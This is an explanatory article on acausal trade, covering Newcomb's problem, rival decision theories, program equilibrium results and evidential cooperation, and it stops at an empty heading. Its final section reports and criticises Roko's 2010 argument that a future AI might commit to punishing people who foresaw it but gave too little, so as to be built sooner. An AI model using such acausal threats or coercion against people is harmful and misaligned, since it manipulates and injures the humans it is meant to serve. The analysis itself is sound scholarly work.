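# Acausal trade and whether a future AI would reward or punish people who anticipated it

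## What does it mean to reason about agents one cannot affect?

Acausal trade is a proposed form of exchange between agents who have no causal contact, in which each helps the other because it predicts that the other does the same. In 2010 a forum user called Roko applied the idea to a superintelligent AI that people might one day build, and argued that the AI might punish those who had foreseen it but not helped to create it. Could the way such an AI would behave give people a reason to act now, and could their actions give the AI a reason to reward or punish them?

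What people do now can affect a later AI in the ordinary causal way, and anyone who was sure it would punish them would have an ordinary reason to avoid the punishment. The AI cannot influence their actions in this way, because by the time it exists they have already helped or failed to help. If it still had a reason to punish for the sake of influencing them, the reason would have to be that they had predicted its conduct and acted on the prediction. Since 1969, philosophers working in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, have argued about whether an earlier prediction of an act can be a reason to perform it, even though the act can no longer change the prediction.

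### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the argument's central case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box that holds £1,000 and an opaque box that holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would leave the £1,000. The predictor has since gone away. The chooser knows all of this.

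| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Down each column, taking both boxes yields £1,000 more. Decision theorists call this dominance: one option is better however the rest of the world stands. But a good predictor makes two of the four cells rare. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the chooser makes. Her average payoff, given each choice, is then:

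- one box: 1,000,000p
- two boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

The first is larger when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, which is to say when p is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average £990,000 and two-boxers £11,000. A predictor barely better than a tossed coin is already enough, since the million is a thousand times the sum the chooser gives up. (The figure assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount.)

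In 1974 Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's account of readers' letters about the paradox. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve it, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed ways to cheat or rejected the set-up. Nozick remarked that the two-boxers had made almost no attempt to explain where the one-boxers went wrong. The one-boxers had tried to explain the two-boxers' mistake, but he thought their usual diagnosis too simple. They treated the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor, but its proponents fully expect to get £1,000 and still think it right to take both boxes.

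In Roko's scenario, the AI is the chooser. It acts last, after others have settled the outcome it cares about most. People today are the predictor, and they fill the box if they help to build the AI because of what they expect it to do.

### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty as Newcomb's problem without a predictor, which can seem too fanciful to teach anyone much. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets £10, and if both defect, each gets £1. If only one defects, the defector gets £15 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting dominates because it earns a player £15 instead of £10 if the other cooperates, and £1 instead of nothing if the other defects.

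If the other player is an exact copy, who has the same information and will go through the same reasoning, the two players cannot end up choosing differently. That rules out the two unequal outcomes and leaves £10 each or £1 each. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each player's choice related to the other's as the chooser's is to the contents of the box. He still considered the selfish move rational, which is why he named it "ratting", and conceded that this was controversial.

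Cooperating can be the better choice even with an imperfect copy, but the copy must be more reliable than the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be. If the other player matches one's choice with probability p, cooperating averages 10p and defecting averages 15 − 14p, so cooperating is better only when p exceeds 0.625. How similar must two reasoners be to match that often?

Douglas Hofstadter, who writes on minds and AI, thought that players need only be alike in being rational to reach the same choice. In a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he described a letter he had sent to twenty friends inviting each to play a single round against all the others for real money. Each would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He reasoned that if logic dictates an answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren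 who have never met both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers the first outcome. He called people who reason this way superrational.

Most of Hofstadter's friends did not cooperate. Of the seven whose answers he reports first, five defected, including Gardner and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation does when the game repeats. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the decision but could not escape the thought that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter admitted that nearly everyone had missed the step he considered critical. The argument may be sound for players who all accept it and know that the others do, but these twenty bright people did not meet that condition, even though a friend had chosen them and given them the same letter. That is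 a reason for caution about extending the argument to agents who have far less in common.

Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself in another half of the universe, beyond any physical influence. He wrote that if he wanted a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here, because his double could not fail to do the same. He called this "quasi-causing" and held that it was as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done. Much of what follows depends on whether that comparison is justified.

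### What each theory varies and what it holds fixed

Nobody in this dispute objects to maximising expected value. An act's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, then adding the results. The disagreement is over how to interpret "if the agent performs the act". *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as a disagreement about how to construct a hypothetical, in which the agent changes her picture of the world to include the act and must then decide what else to change with it.

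When an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) considers an act, she updates her beliefs about everything the act is evidence about and holds fixed only what she already knows. She weights outcomes by the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act), and so chooses the act that would be the best news. She takes one box because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains the money, and she cooperates with her copy because doing so is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too.

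Under causal decision theory (CDT), she varies only the act and its effects, holding everything else fixed, including the past. The probability is now P(outcome | do(act)), where "do" means that one imagines setting the act from outside, which cuts its links to whatever would normally have produced it. Suppose she thinks the opaque box is full with probability q. Since neither choice changes q, one box is worth 1,000,000q and two boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Against the copy, if q is the probability that the copy cooperates, defecting is worth 1 + 4q pounds more than cooperating. She therefore takes both boxes and defects against the copy, which also defects.

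EDT seems to do best so far, but an example from Nozick counts heavily against it. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also causes a scholarly bent. The other had neither. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he carries the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the son's parentage was settled before he was born. Some defenders of EDT reply that the son can already feel his scholarly bent, so his choice gives him no new evidence about the gene. This "tickle defence" lets him choose the academic career, but the versions of EDT that rely on it also recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

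Anyone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem but still go to graduate school in the gene case must explain how a predictor differs from a gene. Nozick asked for this explanation in his original paper, and the logical decision theories are an attempt to provide it.

Their common idea is to vary the output of the agent's decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted, and to hold fixed whatever does not depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working and both are adding 6288 to 1048, you can learn what one displays by looking at the other, because they are computing the same sum. If both also happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, and repainting one would not change the other. A prediction of the chooser's decision is like the calculator's display, because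 it depends on the same computation as the decision itself. The gene is like the paint, since it does not depend on any model of the son's deliberations. Someone who follows a logical theory therefore takes one box, cooperates with her copy and becomes an academic.

One can see the difference between the two cases without accepting the theory, because CDT also treats them differently. A follower of CDT would sign a binding pledge to take one box if she were offered it before the predictor examined her, because signing would cause the million to be there. If the son follows CDT, he would turn down a pledge to play baseball, because signing it would do nothing for his health.

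One version of the logical approach is timeless decision theory, which *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presents as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of an abstract computation and picks the output for which the world as a whole goes best. Before Yudkowsky published this paper, Wei Dai described another version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which others came to call updateless decision theory. An agent who follows this version chooses a policy, which is a plan for each situation she might meet. She judges the policy by how it fares across all the worlds she cares about, including those her own observations have since ruled out.

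In Dai's example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Once she learns that the coin landed heads, paying can gain her nothing, so an agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses. Judged from before the toss, however, an agent who starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if she would pay on heads, and $100 if she would refuse. The updateless agent therefore pays, because she keeps to the policy that looked best before she learned how the coin landed.

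The 2017 paper restates the approach for academic philosophers as functional decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) reduces it to CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and "cause" covers logical connections as well as physical ones. The theory differs from EDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the chooser to leave the £1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal theorist does, because the choice gives no further evidence about what the boxes contain. A functional theorist leaves the £1,000, because people disposed to take it hardly ever find the second box full.

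The approach has a serious gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. There is no satisfactory theory of what would have happened if a procedure had given a different output. A procedure that yields "cooperate" does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would have happened had it yielded "defect" is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. The gap matters little when the predictor runs an exact simulation, because then we know that the simulation's answer would change. It matters more when the "predictor" is a person with a vague impression of an AI that nobody has built. The theory currently offers no method for working out which of that person's thoughts would have been different if the AI's procedure had a different output.

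### The case for causal decision theory

Suppose the opaque box has no back, and a friend standing behind it can see whether it contains the million. Whatever she sees, she hopes you will take both boxes, because you will be £1,000 better off than if you take only the opaque one. It is awkward to claim that reason requires taking one box when anyone who knew the contents and wished you well would regret that choice. Nozick put an onlooker behind the box in his 1974 comments for Gardner, and Yudkowsky, who argues for taking one box, includes the friend in his telling of the problem.

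The case for taking both boxes is that the past is fixed and an act deserves credit only for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes an act's efficacy from its auspiciousness. Leaving the £1,000 is auspicious because it is a sign that the million is there, but it does nothing to put it there. On this view, a more accurate predictor does not strengthen the case for one-boxing. Even if the prediction is certain to be right, the person who leaves with £1,000,000 could have left with £1,001,000.

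The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has rewarded irrationality, and that being rewarded for a choice does not make it wise. The economist William Bamberger, who wrote to *Scientific American*, added that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average winnings of two groups, when the question is what a given person would get from each option. A two-boxer who finds an empty box could not have won the million by choosing differently. Causal theorists can also grant that someone warned in advance would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that the act itself is a mistake.

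Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the charge of rewarding irrationality assumes what is in dispute. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people decide, not how they decide it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. The charge would be fair if the predictor instead paid people for following an arbitrary rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They also find it odd to call a theory correct when its followers would gladly commit in advance to acting against it, though some causal theorists see nothing wrong with that. The reply puts some of the burden of proof back on causal theorists, but it doesn't answer the argument about the friend behind the box.

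The dispute remains open. Newcomb would have taken one box; Benford (2010), a physicist who worked with him, recalls him asking why anyone would fight a God-like being. Nozick favoured taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a formal challenge from the philosopher Adam Elga, while *Two-boxing is irrational* argues against taking both boxes but grants that many philosophers, perhaps most, disagree. Yudkowsky points out that experiments cannot settle the dispute, because the theories disagree only about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

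An AI would act on whatever decision theory it had, whether or not philosophers had shown that theory to be correct. An AI that followed causal decision theory would see no way to influence what people did before it existed by rewarding or punishing them for it, but one that followed a logical decision theory might.

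## How could two agents trade without any contact?

A player who faces her own copy in the prisoner's dilemma does well by cooperating, because the copy reasons as she does and makes the same choice. Trade is harder, since the two agents may want entirely different things. Each has to give up some of what it wants to make what the other wants, and cannot check that the other does the same.

Each agent reaches that decision in four steps. First, it must think the other is likely enough to exist, although it will never see direct evidence. Second, it infers what such an agent would want, perhaps by asking what kinds of mind tend to arise and what they tend to value. Third, it predicts whether the other would give to an agent that gives and refuse one that doesn't. Finally, it gives if it predicts that the other will give in return, and otherwise keeps its resources. The other agent goes through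 the same steps.

### A trade between two regions

Suppose two regions of the universe are so far apart that nothing can pass between them. The agent in each region can make either 10 units of what it wants or 20 units of what the other wants. Each cares how much of its favoured good exists anywhere, so it benefits from goods it will never see. People have similar preferences when they care about strangers in countries they will never visit. The table shows how many units of its favoured good an agent ends up with.

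| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 20 | 0 |
| Keep | 30 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping yields 10 more units whatever the other agent does, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) keeps. Two such agents end up with 10 each, when they could have had 20 each by cooperating.

For an agent that takes account of the link between the two choices, the better choice depends on how strong the link is. Let p be the probability that the choices match. Giving is worth 20p. Keeping is worth 10 + 20(1 − p), because the agent keeps its own 10 units and gets another 20 if the other agent gives. Giving is better when 20p > 10 + 20(1 − p), or p > 0.75.

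The threshold falls as the gains from trade rise. If each agent could make 100 units for the other instead of 20, any p above 0.55 would be enough. If each could make only 10, no value of p would be high enough. Doubt about whether the other agent exists raises the threshold. If each can make 20 units and the other agent exists with probability e, giving is better only when e(2p − 1) is more than 0.5. So e has to be above 0.5 even with a perfect match, and above 0.625 with a 90% match.

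Defenders of acausal trade argue that cheating fails against a good predictor, even though neither agent could detect or punish it. They say each agent is predicting what the other finally does, including any last-minute change of mind. If one agent plans to back out, a good predictor will have kept its own 10 units in response. Only an agent whose partner has misjudged it can get the 30 units that come from keeping while the other gives.

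The strength of the reply depends on how accurate the prediction is. It won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who regards the other region's choice as fixed, like the contents of Newcomb's boxes. An evidential theorist who somehow learned that the other agent had given would keep, while a functional or updateless agent would still give, just as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

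### How two predictors avoid an endless regress

The predictor in Newcomb's problem models a chooser who does not model it in any detail, but in an acausal trade each agent is trying to predict an agent that is trying to predict it. If each decides by simulating the other, every simulation must contain another simulation, without end, and neither agent reaches a decision.

Most of the formal work on this problem concerns computer programs, because one program can read another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". The rule only compares two texts, so it avoids an endless regress in which each program predicts the other's predictions. If one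 player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player therefore gains by switching, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. R. P. McAfee and J. V. Howard had each found the same rule in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz also proved a general result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. These programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies could produce, provided that each player gets at least her threat point, which is the most she can secure when all the others try to minimize her payoff. They do this by punishing any player whose program differs from the rest. In the two-region example, the threat point is 10 units, so one possible equilibrium gives both agents 20. In another, the first agent always gives and the second gives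 three times in four, so the first gets 15 units and the second gets 22.5. The theorem doesn't determine which of these deals the agents would reach.

The rule works only if the programs match exactly. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that a stray space would break it. So would a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players could prevent this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that requires contact. Programs that look for looser signs of cooperation in each other's text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which entrants' programs searched each other for particular words. He thought that the winner had contained the right words and defected anyway.

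Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each seems to be waiting for the other to move first, which makes it look as though both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without hints, a version of the question of what two FairBots would do. All of them got it wrong at first, and so did he.

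The two programs do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove, of some statement, "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find a proof that its opponent cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

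Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Assuming the axioms are sound, one can also prove that an opponent can't exploit them by cheating. If a program were going to back out at the last moment, that step would be in its code, so no proof that it cooperates would exist.

FairBot misses some chances to exploit other programs, since it cooperates even with one that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. In the two-region case, an agent like PrudentBot would give only to an agent that refuses to give to those who never give, so an agent that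 gives regardless can't expect anything back.

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, isn't strictly a program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether a proof of it exists. Critch therefore limited the search to proofs below a certain length. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs and showed that agents of this kind cooperate with each other once their limits are high enough. The result covers any two agents that are what he calls fair, which roughly means that they always cooperate if they find a short enough proof that their opponent will cooperate. He also points out that each program benefits from its opponent reading its code, which happens before the program makes its decision. This makes the case similar to Newcomb's problem, and he concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for describing such agents.

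A third approach returns to simulation but ensures that it stops. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5%, there are 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and the program at each layer above copies that, so both original programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

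The program's drawback is that it sometimes cooperates with a cheat. In the two-region game, an agent that always keeps would average 10 + 20ε units against it, which is still less than the 20 units from mutual giving as long as ε is below a half. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, later proved that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. This program and PrudentBot also cooperate if PrudentBot's second test allows for the small chance of unconditional cooperation. These results are encouraging for strangers, who are unlikely to choose the same method. The rule that demands identical text, by contrast, cooperates with none of the others.

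Simulation is harder with more than two players. With three, each simulation has to run two opponents and starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so simulations multiply faster than they end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. With this change, they prove a folk theorem almost as general as Tennenholtz's. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Regions that have never been in contact have no obvious source of shared random numbers, but a folk theorem still holds without them when each player's payoff is the sum of what the players separately contribute, as in the two-region example. *Commitment games with conditional information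 disclosure* extends the approach to players with private information, which strangers would certainly have.

These results all show that mutual prediction need not be circular, and that cooperation can be stable when it isn't. But they assume that each program has the other's exact code and can compare it with its own, prove things about it or run it. Someone must have handed the code over, which is already a kind of contact. Oesterheld told Filan that he might have a vague model of how another person's brain works but couldn't run that person. This seriously limits any trade in which one side is human. Agents without access to each other's code need some other reason to expect their choices to match.

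### Cooperation through similarity

Two agents might be able to trade without contact if they think alike. In 2017 Oesterheld proposed that people may already be able to cooperate with distant strangers on this basis, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Treutlein (2023) sets out the argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe is probably vast or infinite and contains an enormous number of civilisations. Some of their inhabitants reason so much like people on Earth that a decision made here is evidence about the decisions made there. The agents may value different things. If pursuing any one value brings diminishing returns, everyone would do better if each agent spent some of its resources on the others' values. An agent that does so gets evidence that others like it are doing the same.

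Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), someone who campaigns for her own moral views gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, so the efforts may cancel out. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade, which he thinks of as working by mutual simulation. But he thinks humans might manage ECL, while trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

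The two agents must reason alike but want different things, since agents with identical values have nothing to trade. These requirements are in tension, and the hardest part of the argument to assess is how far a person's choice about her values is evidence about the choice of someone with different values. Treutlein sets aside the question of how anyone could tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other.

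Treutlein models the rest mathematically. Each agent has a type, consisting of its values and situation, and uses its own type as evidence about the others' likely types. He assumes that agents follow evidential decision theory, that there are finitely many of them, that they commit to a compromise once and for all, and that the value each gets from all the others adds up. The last assumption excludes agents who care about average wellbeing across the universe. He acknowledges that assuming finitely many agents is awkward too, because a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite.

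When there are very many agents, what an agent makes for itself in its own region is a tiny part of its total. Suppose a fraction f of all agents want what the agent in the second region wanted in the earlier example, the rest want what the agent in the first region wanted, and all of them make the same choice. If everyone gives, an agent of the first type gets 20 units from each agent of the second type but loses the 10 units that each agent of its own type would have made. The trade benefits it when 20f > 10(1 − f), which means when f is above one third. Its decision therefore depends on its beliefs about which other agents exist. Agents of different types may hold different beliefs about this, and the differences can reduce or eliminate the gains from trade.

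The agents also have to settle on a particular deal. In an example Treutlein adapts from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Every unit either person spends on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units from either person add √(2x) to his. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. If each spends only 1.5 units on Bob's goals, Alice gets 12 and Bob gets about 3.46. Both deals are better for both agents than no deal, but Alice prefers the second and Bob prefers the first, and they can't negotiate.

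Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains compared with having no deal. In the example, each would spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so it may stand out to reasoners who have never met. Treutlein prefers it to Oesterheld's suggestion of rescaling everyone's utility function and maximising the total, which can leave some participants worse off than if they had not joined. He also proves that, whichever deal they choose, the agents can get all the available gains only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of utilities. A reader commenting on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on norms among distant agents, infers that an agent's own values should then have only a very minor influence on its actions.

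The Nash solution depends on what would happen without a deal, which is unclear in ECL because nobody actually bargains. One natural assumption is that everyone would pursue their own goals. Another is that each agent would do whatever most strengthened its bargaining position, including harming the others, but Treutlein shows that this can produce compromises worse than no deal. Groups of agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and trading among themselves. Treutlein proves that there is always a division of the gains that no group would do better by leaving, if defectors expect the remaining agents to choose whichever of their own efficient outcomes is worst for the defectors. If the remaining agents would just return to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such division, because cooperation between two agents can harm a third.

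His main result on equilibrium has the same limitation as Tennenholtz's theorem. It uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions are correlated under which each agent's action has the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Any outcome that is better for everyone than their ordinary selfish equilibrium qualifies. Because so many outcomes qualify, two agents with different but equally reasonable ideas about which one to aim for may fail to trade.

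The reasoning is also circular. An evidential agent is supposed to first form beliefs about what others will do if she acts in a certain way, and then choose. But the others are forming their beliefs about her at the same time, so she can't settle her beliefs about them without already making some of her own choices. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem with his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

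### What could break the trade

Armstrong (2017) wrote the series *Acausal trade* because he felt he had never really understood the subject. Its opening post puts each agent in a separate room. Each agent exists with some probability, never meets the others, and can act only in its own room, where it may sacrifice some of its own utility to increase that of agents elsewhere. Armstrong had expected to find subtle theoretical problems, but he concluded that most of the difficulties were practical.

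Uncertainty about which agents exist reduces the gains from acausal trade in two ways. An agent with fewer likely partners expects to receive less, and the remaining partners also contribute less because they have less to gain. Armstrong calls this a double decrease. Treutlein found the same effect in a model with two types of agent, where the benefit from resources rises with their square root. When each type thinks that half of all agents belong to the other type, the best symmetrical deal has everyone spending half their resources on the other type's goals, which raises everyone's expected utility by 41%. When each type thinks the other makes up a quarter of all agents, everyone spends only a tenth of their resources this way and gains about 5%. The decline is slower if the returns to resources diminish faster, as they do with a logarithmic utility function.

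An unusual agent is at a disadvantage in this kind of trade because the others know only what they can infer about it from the general conditions of the universe, such as how often life evolves and what it tends to become. The agent knows that it exists but can't tell them. How much they give it will depend on how likely they think such agents are, so a very strange agent may get almost nothing.

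Even agents that do think of each other may have incompatible goals or decision procedures. They may also disagree about what is fair. Armstrong's simple model counts a deal as fair when both sides get the same benefit on their own utility scales, but nothing determines how to compare the two scales, so gains that are equal by one measure may be unequal by another. He regards dividing the gains and avoiding extortion as perennial problems. Designers may also have built some agents not to trade acausally. Armstrong says there may be so many potential agents that a good deal of acausal trade happens anyway, but he warns that a trader's partners exist only in its head, so bias and error can easily affect its estimates of what they would do.

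A more radical proposal would include agents that never come into existence. Before anyone knew which agents would exist, they might all have agreed to serve one another's goals whatever happened. If every agent now honoured that agreement, they would all maximise a single joint utility function and put some effort into the goals of agents who can never do anything in return. Armstrong's title for his post on this subject includes the phrase "selling non-existence insurance too late". An agent deciding whether to join already exists, so it would gain nothing from such insurance and has no apparent reason to accept the deal. It is also unclear where the agents would get shared probabilities, or how much effort they would owe to logically impossible agents. Armstrong allows that such deals may be possible but excludes them from his basic model.

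An updateless agent has more reason to join. She might honour a deal made before she existed because that policy looked best beforehand, which is also why she pays $100 after losing the predictor's coin toss. But it doesn't follow that the deal exists. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that updateless choice is the best way to exploit coordination that agents already have, but that it doesn't help establish coordination among agents who had never thought about each other.

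Most of this work concerns agents who never meet, but an AI that rewarded or punished people for their past actions would have contact with them. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, distinguishes playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next universe from playing against a copy in the next room, whom one will meet after both have chosen. He calls only the first case "fully acausal", and says that his simple method of breaking acausal trade works there but fails in the second case. A future AI is closer to the copy in the next room, because people's choices help determine whether it exists, and once it exists it can find out what they chose and reward or punish those who are still alive.

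## What did Roko argue in 2010, and what followed?

On 23 July 2010, Roko Mijic posted his argument about a future AI on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Roko was a prolific contributor there and an intern at the Singularity Institute, a charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The idea of an acausal threat, which works only because its target predicts it, was already circulating before Roko's post. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptical website that often criticises LessWrong, gives the history. Armstrong had written about "acausal blackmail" in March 2010 as a consequence of timeless decision theory. By July, people at the institute were discussing something close to Roko's scenario, and Roko mentioned in his post that it had given one of them terrible nightmares. In his version,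 a benevolent AI threatens the people who were trying to create it.

### A benevolent AI that punishes its supporters

The post was an attack on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a superintelligent AI. Nobody can write down everything people value, and an AI that followed a list written today would preserve today's moral mistakes. Under CEV, the AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes they turned out to share. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, but in 2010 people on LessWrong still discussed it as a plan for a "friendly" AI, meaning one that preserves what humans value.

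Roko wrote for readers who knew the site's jargon, but his central argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A benevolent AI could prevent enormous harm, so by its own standards it is better for it to exist sooner.
2. It can commit itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than they could to reduce them.
3. Some of these people will foresee the commitment and give more because of it.
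4. If the AI follows something like timeless decision theory, it will count the extra giving as a benefit of its policy, even though the giving comes first.
5. So the AI has a reason to punish, and it will do so if the benefit outweighs the suffering.

Step 1 depends on the number of people who die while the AI doesn't exist, about 150,000 a day. If punishing 1,000 donors brought the AI into existence one day sooner, it could save 150 lives for each person it punished. Roko agreed that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

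Roko set the standard for donors at 100% of their disposable income and suggested that the AI might punish the less generous half. Anyone who had never thought about the risks would be safe, because a threat can't influence a person who doesn't foresee it. The future might therefore be full of pleasure for people who had ignored the problem and a living hell for many who had tried to help. Donors who gave more out of fear of punishment would be in the greatest danger, because they had shown that the threat could influence them. Some readers therefore thought that merely reading the post had put them at risk.

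The fifth step is doubtful even if one accepts the other four. An AI following CEV would do what people would want on reflection, rather than simply add up lives and suffering, and few people would want it to torture charitable donors. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no such AI would do this, and added that if he had expected it of some design, he would have built a different one. His answer depends on a guess about what people would want after long reflection, but it is a much safer guess than Roko's. His answer doesn't refute the first four steps, though, because an AI with almost any goal would have some reason to want to exist sooner.

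### Roko's conclusion and the lottery ticket

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. A commenter objected that threats of torture would make people storm the institute's gates instead of sending it money. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI punish people who worked on reducing risk.

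Many later accounts reversed this and presented the argument as a reason to help build the AI. RationalWiki's article opens by comparing it to Pascal's wager and describing it as a reason to fund such projects, although further down the editors report what Roko wanted changed. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* poses a dilemma in which we make ourselves obsolete if we help the AI and risk eternal punishment if we don't. In a 2018 episode of the comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer cites the argument as his reason for agreeing to work on AI.

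The reversal is a mistake about what Roko wanted, but an understandable one. "If we build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little" can be a reason to give more or to build something else. A person who thinks the AI is coming whatever she does might give more to protect herself, a response Roko considered in the post. People who can decide together what to build have the better option of not building that AI.

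Roko also offered individual donors a way out, which gave the post its title, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. The day before, he had written about how hard it was to give everything to the cause without neglecting one's family. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. His solution relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. A donor would resolve to give all her lottery winnings to the cause, then buy a ticket. In some branch she would win and donate a fortune, and Roko suggested that this would count as keeping her side of the bargain in every branch. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

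The AI seems to have little reason to accept. Suppose a £1 ticket has one chance in ten million of winning £5 million. Averaged over all the branches, the gamble raises 50p, half as much as donating the pound directly. An AI that wanted to be built sooner would prefer the pound, unless a fortune in one branch could achieve far more than the same money spread across all of them.

### Alice and Bob

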